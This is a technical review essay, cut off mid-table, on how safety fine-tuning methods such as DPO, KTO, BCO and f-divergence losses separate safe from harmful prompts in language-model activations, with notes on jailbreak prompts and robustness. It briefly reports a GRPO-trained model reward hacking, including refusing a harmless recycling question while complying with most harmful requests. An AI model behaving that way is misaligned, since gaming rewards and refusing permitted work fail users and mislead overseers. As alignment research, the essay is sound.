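A small example shows how such an update separates the groups. Suppose a layer turns two numbers into three:

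$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Before tuning, no input can affect the third number in the output. A safe input (1, 0) gives (1, 0, 0), an unsafe input (0.6, 0.8) gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the two outputs are 0.89 apart. The update's effect depends only on the input's second number, so the safe output stays the same while the unsafe one becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0.8), which increases the distance to 1.20.

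### The shape of the unsafe cluster

The update also changed the shape of the unsafe cluster. Jain and colleagues computed a covariance matrix for each group from activations at the last operand, and used its singular values to measure the variance along each main direction. After DPO at the higher learning rate, one direction in the sixth block accounted for 62% of the total variance for the unsafe inputs, but only 12% for the safe ones. Supervised tuning and unlearning had a similar effect.

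The paper's text describes this as a lower spread, while a figure caption describes it as a greater spread in a single direction. The caption fits the mechanism better. If unsafe inputs trigger the update to different degrees, they receive different amounts of the same new component, which moves their centroid and stretches the cluster along that component. Stretching the cluster increases its spread $R$, which lowers τ, so the wider gap would not come from the unsafe cluster becoming tighter.

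This would also mean that the tuned model does not sharply divide inputs into two kinds. Some unsafe inputs would trigger the update only weakly and end up close to the safe cluster. In the experiment, jailbreak prompts did move toward that cluster.

### Scaling the weight change

If $\Delta W$ produces the clusters, applying more or less of it should move them. Jain and colleagues tested this with

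$$W_\alpha = W + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

for ten values of α from 0 to 1.5. At α = 0 this is the model before safety tuning and at α = 1 the model after it, while larger values go beyond anything that training produced. The gap widened steadily as α rose, the Fisher criterion rose with it, and the variance of the unsafe inputs became more concentrated in one direction.

In the small example, the distance between the two outputs is $\sqrt{0.8 + 0.64\,\alpha^2}$, which grows from 0.98 at α = 0.5 to 1.50 at α = 1.5. Any update that mainly affects one group and writes in an unused direction will produce this pattern in its own layer. The test checks whether the pattern also survives several layers of attention and nonlinear functions, which was less certain.

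The test is good evidence that the weight change causes the separation. It doesn't show that the separation causes refusals, because $\Delta W$ alters both at once. One result suggests that the gap can widen without a matching increase in refusals. Raising α above 1 widened the gap in the supervised, DPO and unlearning versions, but only the supervised version became more resistant to jailbreak prompts with little loss of performance on safe inputs.

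### Sensitivity to small changes

Jain and colleagues also measured how strongly the model's output reacts to small changes in its input. Let $h_j(x)$ be the raw score that the model gives to token $j$ as the first output token. The local sensitivity at $x$ is

$$\Big\lVert \nabla_x \max_j h_j(x) \Big\rVert$$

The printed formula has "argmax", but this should be "max", because a token's index has no useful gradient and the text clearly refers to the top score. After safety tuning, this sensitivity fell for unsafe inputs and rose for safe ones. The fall was larger for DPO and unlearning than for supervised tuning.

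A fall in sensitivity makes sense because the model now gives every unsafe input the same answer, so its output need not depend closely on the details of the request. Jain and colleagues infer that attacks should be harder to find against the less sensitive models. The measure only partly supports this. It tracks the top token's score, but a refusal fails when another token overtakes the null token, which depends on the difference between their scores. The measure also describes very small changes to the input vectors, whereas a jailbreak prompt may replace whole words.

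### The comparison with Llama

To see whether the clusters appear in real language models, Jain and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with their chat versions. They wrote about 50 short prompts, each built from an operator and an operand, and used GPT-4 to expand the set to 500 per group. Safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters in the chat models but not in the base models. Moving Llama-2-7B's weights towards and then past those of its chat version widened the gap much as it had in the small model.

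This comparison can't isolate safety tuning, let alone preference tuning. Meta has not released a version of Llama-2 with only instruction tuning, so Jain and colleagues used the base model instead, a limitation they acknowledge. Their $\Delta W$ for Llama-2 therefore contains all the changes that turned the base model into a chat assistant, including those that let it follow harmless instructions.

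A second difficulty is that the safe and unsafe Llama prompts printed in the appendix share only one verb, "design", whereas most operators in the artificial language are safe with some operands and unsafe with others. The other verbs in the unsafe prompts are "hijack", "steal", "injure" and "poison", and those in the safe prompts include "write", "help" and "teach". A chat model that had merely become better at distinguishing verbs could show a wider gap on these prompts.

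As in the small model, the text of the refusals will also account for part of the wider gap. Scoring prompts against their own centroids creates a spurious gap, but this matters less here because it should appear in the base models too.

The weight analysis is also weaker for Llama. The first MLP matrices in Llama-2-7B turn 4,096 numbers into 11,008, so even a random direction would typically have a sine of about 0.79 or more. Jain and colleagues report large values for $\Delta W$ in every block, but had no control model with ordinary instruction tuning for comparison. The contrast between safe and unsafe prompts is more informative. Activations for unsafe prompts moved further out of the space the base model had used than activations for safe prompts did, and the difference grew with depth.

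A figure in the AQI paper almost certainly shows the six-block model again, so it shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence or as confirmation in a full-size model. Borah and colleagues plot τ for an instruction-tuned, an unlearning-tuned and a DPO-tuned model, under the heading that safety fine-tuning increases the separation of safe and unsafe prompts. They don't name the model in the caption, but the plot covers layers 1 to 6, and its labels use $\eta_M$, Jain and colleagues' symbol for their higher learning rate. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, and the gap in the original experiment is clearest in the deepest layers, so six early layers of a large model would be an odd choice.

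### What DPO changes in larger models

Several studies have examined the effect of DPO on real language, but none of those below repeats the artificial-language experiment. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained the 24-layer GPT-2 medium to produce less toxic text. Each preference pair contained a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same Wikipedia sentence. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic output, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

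Fine-tuning barely changed the weights. Every part of the model kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, including the MLP neurons that promote toxic words when they fire. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the hidden states, which then triggered those neurons less. Lee and colleagues confirmed that the neurons still worked by making seven of them ten times easier to trigger, which raised toxicity back up to 0.458.

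As in the small model, the tuning changed little and left the old abilities in place. Lee and colleagues describe the shift as an offset. An offset that moved every prompt by the same amount would leave the distances between prompts unchanged, so the gap can widen only if safe and unsafe prompts shift differently. Lee and colleagues plotted the shift for prompts that provoke toxicity, so the plot doesn't show what happened to harmless ones.

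A fixed offset has some mathematical basis. *MetaSteer* (2026), a paper on controlling models by altering their activations, points out that the difference in log-probability between two candidate tokens is a linear function of the final hidden state. DPO therefore pushes the hidden state in a fixed direction for each pair of tokens, but that direction differs between pairs, so a shared offset is only an approximation.

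The approximation is poor on general preference data. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) took the average difference between preferred and rejected answers in 1,000 examples and added this vector at every token. The preference loss dropped from 6.99 to 5.39, but a method that adapted the change to the context did better. Most of what preference tuning learns about varied requests evidently depends on the request, so tuning could still separate them.

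Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the toxic-neuron account in four models. They set selected neurons in each original model to their average activation after DPO and measured how far toxicity fell. The table gives the resulting scores. "Toxic neurons" are the 256 neurons most closely aligned with a toxicity probe, and "all helpful neurons" are those that moved away from toxicity during DPO.

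| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Toxic neurons only | All helpful neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for 2.5% to 24% of the effect of DPO. The rest comes from small shifts across the whole network, with 52% to 58% of neurons moving away from toxicity and the others towards it. The last column sometimes beats DPO, probably because it leaves out the neurons that moved towards toxicity.

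These results are compatible with the finding that a few directions dominate $\Delta W$, since a single direction in activation space can combine small contributions from thousands of neurons. But they make it doubtful that a handful of specialised neurons, like those Jain and colleagues found in their small model, would explain much in a large one. The small model had to learn only one refusal, which consisted of one token repeated.

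Real refusals also seem to involve more than one direction. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied how activations shifted when they trained Llama-3-8B to refuse jailbreak prompts. One dominant direction governed refusal, but several smaller ones, representing features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories, could strengthen or weaken the dominant one. A score based only on the distance between two centroids would combine all of these directions into one number.

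### A challenge to the idea of a safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) present the most direct challenge in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They looked for directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models and found none. They took the weight change between a base model and its aligned version and extracted its top output directions. Then they trained the aligned model further, on either mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new update that lay in those directions. Directions specific to safety should matter for the harmful training but not for the mathematics.

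The top directions made both harmful training and mathematics training more effective than randomly chosen directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions reflect learning in general. In Llama-2-7B, however, the top directions had a clearer advantage for harmful training. Keeping half of the directions raised harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.74 to 2.61 with the top directions and to about 2.1 with random ones. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 0.20 to 0.26 with the top directions and to 0.25 with random ones.

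They repeated the weight tests on a Llama-3.2-1B model safety-tuned only with DPO and got the same result. This is a problem for defences that try to protect safety by freezing or filtering certain directions in the weights. It is less of a problem for the mechanism in the six-block model, which concerns the inputs that trigger $\Delta W$. An update can respond mainly to unsafe inputs and still write in directions that are useful for other tasks.

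Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations for mathematics problems with those for two sets of harmful prompts. They measured how much the main directions of each set overlapped. The harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics. They infer from this that models do not keep safe and unsafe prompts apart.

The inference doesn't follow, because overlap between directions doesn't measure distance. Suppose safe activations lie close to (10, 2) and unsafe ones close to (10, −2). A straight line separates the two groups perfectly, but their main directions are almost parallel, and their overlap on this measure is 0.85 out of 1. Subtracting each group's average first would not help, since that would remove the distance between the averages. The activation test also left out the model tuned only with DPO, so it can't show whether DPO moved the two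 groups of prompts apart.

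## Why would a preference loss push prompts apart, and which losses do so most?

In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, DPO widened the gap between safe and unsafe prompts more than supervised tuning did, even though the DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of answers. Haldar and colleagues offered an explanation in February 2025. They argued that preference losses estimate how much preferred answers differ from rejected ones, and that a model that minimises such a loss ends up sorting its prompts into safe and harmful. The first claim rests on a short derivation. The second is about the model's answers, so applying it to hidden states requires a further argument, and the distances they measured follow the theory only loosely.

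### Two distributions of answers

In preference data, the pairs $(x, y_w)$ of a prompt and its preferred answer form the distribution $\mathcal D^+$, and the pairs $(x, y_l)$ of a prompt and its rejected answer form $\mathcal D^-$. Both contain the same prompts and differ only in which answers go with which prompts. A divergence between $\mathcal D^+$ and $\mathcal D^-$ (a number that is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ) therefore does not measure the distance between safe and harmful prompts.

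The losses act on the implicit reward from the DPO formula, $r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. This reward starts at zero for every answer, then becomes positive for answers that gain probability during training and negative for answers that lose it.

### How minimising the loss estimates a divergence

BCO, which treats $r$ as the raw output of a classifier, gives the easiest case to derive. Leaving out a shift that BCO also applies to the reward, the loss is

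$$L = -\mathbb E_{+}\big[\ln \sigma(r)\big] - \mathbb E_{-}\big[\ln(1-\sigma(r))\big]$$

where $\mathbb E_+$ and $\mathbb E_-$ are averages over $\mathcal D^+$ and $\mathcal D^-$. Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the probabilities of one particular prompt–answer pair under the two distributions. That pair contributes $-p_+\ln s - p_-\ln(1-s)$ to the loss, with $s = \sigma(r)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives

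$$s^* = \frac{p_+}{p_+ + p_-}, \qquad r^* = \ln\frac{p_+}{p_-}$$

The best reward for an answer is therefore the logarithm of how much more often it occurs as a preferred answer than as a rejected one. Now write $m = (p_+ + p_-)/2$ for the average of the two distributions, so that $s^* = p_+/(2m)$. Putting this back into the loss gives

$$L^* = \ln 4 - \mathrm{KL}(p_+\,\Vert\, m) - \mathrm{KL}(p_-\,\Vert\, m) = \ln 4 - 2\,\mathrm{JS}(\mathcal D^+, \mathcal D^-)$$

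where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. As training lowers the loss, the quantity $(\ln 4 - L)/2$ rises towards the true divergence from below.

The general version replaces the logarithms with any convex function $f$ for which $f(1) = 0$. The resulting f-divergence is the average of $f(p_+/p_-)$ over $\mathcal D^-$. The conjugate of $f$ is $f^*(u) = \sup_t\,(ut - f(t))$, so $tu - f^*(u) \le f(t)$ for any $t$ and $u$. Choosing $t = p_+/p_-$ and $u = g(r)$, where $g$ is an increasing function that keeps $u$ within the allowed range, and averaging over $\mathcal D^-$ gives

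$$\mathbb E_+\big[g(r)\big] - \mathbb E_-\big[f^*(g(r))\big] \;\le\; D_f(\mathcal D^+\,\Vert\,\mathcal D^-)$$

The negative of the left side is a loss called FDO (f-divergence optimizer), and each choice of $f$ gives a different version. Haldar and colleagues also match KTO with the total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute difference between two distributions. They introduce KLDO, a loss that estimates the KL divergence.

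| Loss, in simplified form | Formula | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | $\mathbb E_+[1-\sigma(r)] + \mathbb E_-[\sigma(r)]$ | 1 − total variation |
| BCO | $-\mathbb E_+[\ln\sigma(r)] - \mathbb E_-[\ln\sigma(-r)]$ | ln 4 − 2 × Jensen–Shannon |
| KLDO | $-\mathbb E_+[r] + \ln \mathbb E_-[e^{r}]$ | −KL |
| FDO | $-\mathbb E_+[g(r)] + \mathbb E_-[f^*(g(r))]$ | −f-divergence |

These minima assume that $r$ can take any value, but no answer can have a probability above 1, so $r$ can't exceed $\beta\ln(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a long answer whose original probability was $e^{-50}$ can reach a reward of 5, which is usually enough, while a stock refusal that the model originally gave half the time is limited to a reward of at most 0.07.

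Suppose there is one prompt with two possible answers, refusing and complying, each with an original probability of one half. The preferred answer is a refusal in 90% of records, and the rejected answer is a refusal in 10%. The ideal reward for refusing would be $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, far above the cap. The lowest loss the model can reach implies a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.20 instead of the true 0.37. The loss therefore gives only a rough estimate of the divergence when answers are short and predictable.

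### Why DPO's divergence saturates

DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, so its loss doesn't split into one average over $\mathcal D^+$ and another over $\mathcal D^-$. Haldar and colleagues define a separate "DPO divergence" for it. The DPO loss starts at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ when all rewards are zero and can't fall below zero, so it can drop by at most 0.69 however different the two sets of answers are.

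The next table applies the formulas to the two-answer case, this time letting $r$ take any value. The data become more one-sided with each row, and the rejected answer is the mirror image of the preferred one throughout. The last column shows how far the DPO loss falls from its starting value to its minimum, assuming the two answers in a pair are independent.

| Refusals among preferred answers | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | KL | Drop in DPO loss |
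|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.37 | 1.76 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.64 | 4.50 | 0.68 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.69 | 6.89 | 0.69 |

Between the last two rows, the DPO column rises by 2% and the KL column by 53%. Safety data tend to be one-sided, since almost every preferred answer to a harmful request is a refusal, so most DPO training would take place in the flat region. But total variation and Jensen–Shannon also flatten, so saturation distinguishes KLDO from the other three losses much more clearly than it distinguishes DPO from KTO and BCO.

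The divergence assigned to a loss also depends on how one reads the formula. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) connects RLHF and DPO to the Donsker–Varadhan bound, the same expression for KL that KLDO uses. The DPO loss for one pair is $-r_w + \ln(e^{r_w} + e^{r_l})$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. This resembles the KLDO loss, except that DPO takes the logarithm separately for each pair and includes the preferred answer's term inside it. Including that term keeps the loss above zero.

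### How answers come to sort prompts

The distinction between safe and harmful prompts comes from the data. Haldar and colleagues recommend compliance–refusal data, in which every record contains one answer that complies and one that refuses. The refusal is the preferred answer if the prompt is harmful, and the compliant answer is preferred if the prompt is safe.

If half the prompts are harmful, refusals make up half of the preferred answers and half of the rejected ones. A model that refused more often on every prompt would do better on the harmful prompts and worse on the safe ones. To lower the loss substantially, a model has to make refusal depend on the prompt.

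For BCO, the ideal reward $r^*$ corresponds to a tuned model of the form

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_+}{p_-}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Answers that are preferred more often than rejected gain probability, and the others lose it. Haldar and colleagues call this property alignment consistency. For example, suppose a model originally refuses 20% of all prompts, with $\beta = 1$ for simplicity. Suppose also that, for harmful prompts, refusals are nine times as common among preferred answers as among rejected ones, and compliance is nine times as common among rejected answers as among preferred ones. For safe prompts, both ratios are reversed. The ideal model then refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 0.3% of safe ones. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, 99.7% of the prompts it refuses are harmful.

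Under the classification theorem, the tuned model's answers carry enough information to recover the prompt's safety label. Haldar and colleagues describe the model as implicitly classifying prompts as safe or unsafe.

Ordinary preference pairs carry less of this information. Both answers to a safe question may be helpful, with one clearer than the other, and the preferred answer to a harmful question may be milder instead of a refusal. If the ratio of nine in the example falls to 1.5, the ideal model refuses 36% of harmful prompts and 10% of safe ones, so a refused prompt has only a 78% chance of being harmful. A model can also lower the loss on such data by improving its style on all prompts, without distinguishing safe ones from harmful ones.

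### From answer probabilities to hidden states

The theorem describes probabilities of answers, but it also has implications for hidden states at one place in the network, the last layer at the position where the answer begins. There the model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final hidden state $h$ and that token's vector $u$. If $u_R$ is the vector for the token that opens a refusal and $u_C$ is the vector for the token that opens a helpful answer, the log-odds of refusing rather than helping are $(u_R - u_C)\cdot h$.

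In the compliance–refusal example, these log-odds would be about 3.0 for harmful prompts and −5.8 for safe ones. They differ by 8.8, so the hidden states of the two groups must be at least $8.8/\lVert u_R - u_C\rVert$ apart. The loss therefore guarantees some distance between the groups, provided the first token decides whether the model refuses.

But the guarantee is weak. The base model's hidden states may already be that far apart in a direction that doesn't affect its output, and tuning could then change only the output vectors. The guarantee also doesn't cover earlier layers or the end of the user's instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations track whether a prompt is harmful more closely than whether the model refuses it. It concerns only distance, so if the spread within each group grew as fast as the distance between them, the groups would overlap as much as before.

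Whether preference tuning separates hidden states has to be tested by experiment. Im and Li, in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, report that embeddings become more distinguishable after DPO. Their theory covers the simpler case in which gradient descent changes only the last layer, so the hidden states that feed into it stay fixed. In that case, DPO learns faster when the embeddings are more distinguishable to begin with. They also report that the tuned models are more vulnerable to later misalignment.

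*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead describes DPO as learning a shallow steering vector that shifts activations towards preferred outputs. Such a shift, like the offset Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium, can widen the gap between safe and harmful prompts only if it differs between the two.

### The measured distances

Haldar and colleagues compare the widest range of losses in *f-GRPO & Beyond*. They trained the Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters using LoRA, which learns small additions to the weights instead of changing all of them. Every safety run used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and $\beta = 0.1$. For the direct losses, which use a fixed set of answers, they trained on the compliance–refusal data from the 2025 paper.

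The table gives the Bhattacharyya distance between safe and harmful anchor prompts, based on the first two principal components of the final token's last-layer hidden state.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.48 | 1.16 |
| GRPO | 4.62 | 0.66 |
| DPO | 5.77 | 2.95 |
| KTO | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| BCO | 8.53 | 9.36 |
| FDO, KL | 8.29 | 13.02 |
| FDO, Jensen–Shannon | 9.14 | 13.89 |
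| FDO, Hellinger | 10.89 | 17.95 |
| FDO, total variation | 13.46 | 11.61 |
| FDO, reverse KL | 14.34 | 22.11 |
| FDO, Pearson χ² | 17.33 | 12.76 |
| f-GRPO, six versions | 4.02–6.44 | 3.39–5.75 |
| f-HAL, six versions | 9.74–18.04 | 10.96–20.08 |

Every direct loss increased the distance in both models, which is the theory's main prediction. The differences look larger on this scale than they would as ordinary distances. For two Gaussian clusters of the same shape, a value of 2.48 means they are about 4.5 standard deviations apart. DPO's 5.77 corresponds to about 6.8 standard deviations, BCO's 8.53 to about 8.3, and the highest 7B value, 18.04, to about 12.

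A trained refusal should also show most at the final token, because the training template ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. If the anchor prompts used the same template, part of the increase may reflect refusal rather than better recognition of harm.

### Equal divergences, unequal distances

If the divergence determined the separation, two losses that estimate the same divergence should separate prompts about equally. The table contains two such pairs. For Jensen–Shannon, Haldar and colleagues use $g(r) = \ln 2 + \ln\sigma(r)$ and $f^*(u) = -\ln(2 - e^u)$. Substituting these into the FDO formula gives

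$$-\mathbb E_+\big[\ln\sigma(r)\big] - \mathbb E_-\big[\ln\sigma(-r)\big] - \ln 4$$

which is the simplified BCO loss minus a constant. A constant has no effect on training. The same substitution for total variation gives half the simplified KTO loss, again up to a constant, and the AdamW optimizer in these experiments largely cancels a factor of one half.

The measured distances still differ. In the 1.5B model, BCO reached 9.36 and the Jensen–Shannon version of FDO reached 13.89. The gap is larger for total variation, where KTO reached 5.99 and FDO 13.46 in the 7B model, and 4.48 and 11.61 in the 1.5B model. The paired losses otherwise differ mainly in how KTO and BCO shift the reward before applying the formula, and perhaps in how the programs batch the data. These details evidently matter as much as the choice of divergence. Chance may also contribute, since the table gives only one figure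 per loss and model.

The formulas also imply that several losses share the same ideal model. The best reward is $\ln(p_+/p_-)$ for Jensen–Shannon and reverse KL, and $\ln(p_+/p_-) + 1$ for KL, where the extra 1 disappears once the probabilities add up to 1. DPO has the same solution if the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt are independent. Its loss is lowest when

$$\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) = \frac{p_+(y)\,p_-(y')}{p_+(y)\,p_-(y') + p_+(y')\,p_-(y)}$$

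for any two answers $y$ and $y'$, and $r = \ln(p_+/p_-)$ satisfies this. By the theory's own formulas, fully trained models would therefore be identical under DPO, BCO, KL and reverse KL, and so would their answer probabilities. In the 7B model the four distances were 5.77, 8.53, 8.29 and 14.34.

Real training stops long before that point. In clean compliance–refusal data, refusing a harmful prompt is always the preferred answer, so $p_-$ is zero for the refusal and its ideal reward is infinite. Even with the milder ratio of nine from the example, setting $\beta$ to 0.1, as in the experiments, would multiply the odds of refusing by $81^{10}$, or more than $10^{19}$. The measured distances therefore reflect how far each loss had pushed the model when training ended. Haldar and colleagues note in their limitations that different divergences may lead to different training dynamics on finite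 data.

The slopes of the losses partly explain the ranking. Suppose training has brought the preferred answer to a reward of 2.5 and the rejected one to −2.5. DPO's loss depends only on the difference, 5, and the slope that still pushes up the preferred answer is $\sigma(-5) = 0.007$. BCO's loss has a separate term for each answer, so its slope is $\sigma(-2.5) = 0.076$, eleven times as large. For KTO it is 0.070. The order of these slopes (DPO, KTO, BCO) matches the ranking in both models, although AdamW rescales its steps and will reduce the difference somewhat.

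The reverse KL version of FDO has the loss $\mathbb E_+[e^{-r}] + \mathbb E_-[r] - 1$. Its slope for rejected answers is constant, so it keeps pushing their probability down equally hard, which may be why it produced large distances in both models. But the KL version also has a constant slope, for preferred answers, and its distance in the 7B model was the smallest of the six.

That last result fits poorly with the argument from saturation. KL is unbounded and total variation can't exceed 1, yet total variation gave the larger distance in the 7B model, 13.46 against 8.29. In the 1.5B model, KL gave the larger distance. Across the six FDO losses, the rank correlation between the two models is about −0.1, so a loss's rank in one model doesn't help predict its rank in the other. The ranking of GRPO, DPO, KTO and BCO is more dependable because it was the same in both models.

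### When the model writes its own training answers

Haldar and colleagues also extended the theory from direct losses to GRPO, which trains a model on scores for its own answers. Their f-GRPO loss treats above-average answers to a prompt as samples from $\mathcal D^+$ and below-average ones as samples from $\mathcal D^-$, then applies the FDO formula with extra weight on answers whose scores are far from the average. No answer can be both above and below average, so the two distributions never overlap and the divergence is at its maximum whatever the data.

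The ideal policies of the two methods differ, though. GRPO multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of its standardised score, so a below-average answer keeps some probability. Under f-GRPO, with a suitable $g$, such answers end up with none. Hybrid training, called f-HAL, combines both sources of data:

$$L_{\text{f-HAL}} = \lambda\,L_{\text{FDO}} + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{f-GRPO}}$$

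Haldar and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.5$ for the hybrid rows of the table. In the 7B model, all six f-GRPO versions separated prompts less than any of the FDO or hybrid versions.

The methods that sample answers also used different training data, so their weaker separation may not be due to sampling. The scores for GRPO and f-GRPO came from a reward model trained on ordinary helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, while the direct losses used explicit pairs of compliance and refusal. Each GRPO update also compared only four sampled answers. If all four comply with a harmful request, the loss can favour the mildest one but not a refusal.

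Only GRPO reduced the separation, from 1.16 to 0.66 in the smaller model. Haldar and colleagues attribute its poor results to reward hacking, in which a model produces answers that score well without being good. Their example is a 1.5B model that refused to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint. A model that gives the same refusal to every prompt doesn't need to separate safe and harmful prompts at the final token, so the drop fits the theory well.

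The example doesn't fit that model's other results, though. Haldar and colleagues also report that harmful requests succeeded against it 97% of the time on the SALAD benchmark, which should be impossible if it refused everything. Either the recycling answer was unusual, or the grading missed the model's oddly worded refusals.

### Compliance–refusal data against ordinary preferences

Haldar and colleagues tested the effect of the data directly in their 2025 paper, and report in the abstract that compliance–refusal data lead to stronger separation and better safety than standard preference data. A summary of the paper on the website PaperNotes gives figures for two models, both apparently trained with KLDO. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the Bhattacharyya distance was 9.19 with compliance–refusal data and 3.34 with preference data. For a Llama 3.2 model, the distances were 5.75 and 4.53.

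Both differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but the factor is 2.8 for Qwen and only 1.3 for Llama. For Qwen, changing the data mattered about as much as changing the loss. In the same summary, Qwen's values with compliance–refusal data are 4.10 for DPO, 4.25 for KTO and 11.77 for BCO. In the 2026 experiments, the values are 2.95 for DPO, 4.48 for KTO and 9.36 for BCO. BCO has a much higher value than the other two in both sets of results, while DPO and KTO are nearly equal in the first and clearly different in the second.

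Because the data matter so much, the preference loss itself may contribute little. In compliance–refusal data, the preferred answer reveals whether the prompt is safe, so the data effectively label every prompt. Supervised tuning on the preferred answers alone would give the model the same labels, and in Jain and colleagues' small model, such tuning was enough to widen the gap. The 2026 comparison has no supervised model trained on the same answers, so it can't show how much of the rise from 2.48 to 5.77 after DPO came from contrasting the two answers and how much came from seeing refusals at all.

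## How much of the gap exists before preference tuning?

In Haldar and colleagues' experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, safe and harmful prompts were 4.5 standard deviations apart in the base model and 6.8 apart after DPO, so about two-thirds of the final distance already existed in the base model. Other studies give very different impressions of how typical this is. Probes separate harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in base models as in tuned ones, but clustering mostly mixes the two groups in base models and separates them almost completely in tuned ones. Both results are probably right, because probes and clustering depend on different properties of the same activations.

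### Probes find most of it in base models

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* has the best-controlled probe comparison. It covers the base and aligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and two OLMo-2 models. Both versions of each model received the same 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts in the same chat template, so only the weights differed. All the prompts came from one safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. The more common pairing of AdvBench with Alpaca would have been too easy, since a classifier using only weighted word counts separates those two collections with an AUROC of 0.992, compared with 0.834 to 0.846 on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts.

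The table gives the range of probe scores over four depths in each model. The last column shows the distance between the two groups in the base model divided by the distance in the aligned model. Each distance is calculated from the AUROC, assuming that the probe's scores for the two groups follow normal curves of equal spread.

| Model | Base AUROC | Aligned AUROC | Base distance as a share of aligned |
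|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.915–0.944 | 0.958–0.972 | 79–84% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.907–0.944 | 0.946–0.976 | 79–82% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.931–0.943 | 0.961–0.972 | 83–85% |

At layer 14 of Llama, for example, the groups are 2.25 standard deviations apart in the base model and 2.70 in the aligned one. By this measure, about four-fifths of the separation comes from pretraining. The word-count classifier's score corresponds to about 1.4 standard deviations, so vocabulary alone could account for a good part of the separation from pretraining. But every base model scored at least 0.061 higher than the word-count classifier at every depth.

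Two details of the set-up bias the estimate in opposite directions. The benign prompts are those whose recorded answers were all safe, so a harmful question that received only refusals would count as benign. Such labelling errors lower both scores and make the two versions look more alike than they are. The probe apparently reads the end of the chat template, where activations also reflect the decision to refuse, so some of the aligned models' advantage may come from that decision rather than from recognising harm.

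Aligned models also largely retain the distinction between harmful and benign prompts after they stop refusing. When further fine-tuning had removed their refusals, probes trained on the models before that fine-tuning still ranked most of the harmful prompts above benign ones. *Refusal Localizes* attributes the remaining separation to pretraining.

Earlier work reached a similar conclusion on weaker evidence. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to separate malicious from normal prompts using activations from base and chat versions of models from five families. Accuracy passed 95% within the first few layers in both versions, and they concluded that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining. However, the malicious prompts came from three safety benchmarks, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones, so differences in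 wording could explain much of that accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues found a difference between base and chat models in the middle layers. They applied the model's output matrix to intermediate hidden states, which shows what token the model would predict if it stopped there. In Llama-2-7B-chat, normal prompts produced words with a positive tone from about layer 16 to layer 24, while malicious prompts produced negative words or the beginnings of a refusal. The base model produced formatting words such as "answer" for both kinds of prompt.

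*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) finds a similar pattern in 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models by examining what each attention or MLP block adds to the residual stream. Early attention blocks make harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate, and a probe can already decode the difference in base models. After tuning, the MLP blocks push more strongly towards refusal, and do so more specifically on harmful prompts. Most of this effect occurs in the late layers.

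Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, searched pretrained models for the layer where safe and unsafe text differ most, and found that a single direction in that layer's activations separates the two. A linear classifier on that layer worked in fields including law, finance and cybersecurity, and in 16 languages besides English. Because they chose the layer with the largest difference, this is something of a best case. A direction can also be useful to a classifier while accounting for very little of the variation between prompts.

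### Clusters change much more

In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jessica Rumbelow uses an algorithm that sorts activations into regions without labels for which prompts are harmful. The algorithm subtracts a common centre from each activation, scales the result to length 1, and compares it with the activations already stored. If the nearest one is close enough in angle, the new activation joins its region. Otherwise it starts a new region.

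Rumbelow applied this to 1,176 harmful prompts from five benchmarks and 1,176 harmless ones from Alpaca, and calculated the share of harmful prompts that fell in regions with no harmless ones.

| Vectors | Harmful prompts in wholly harmful regions |
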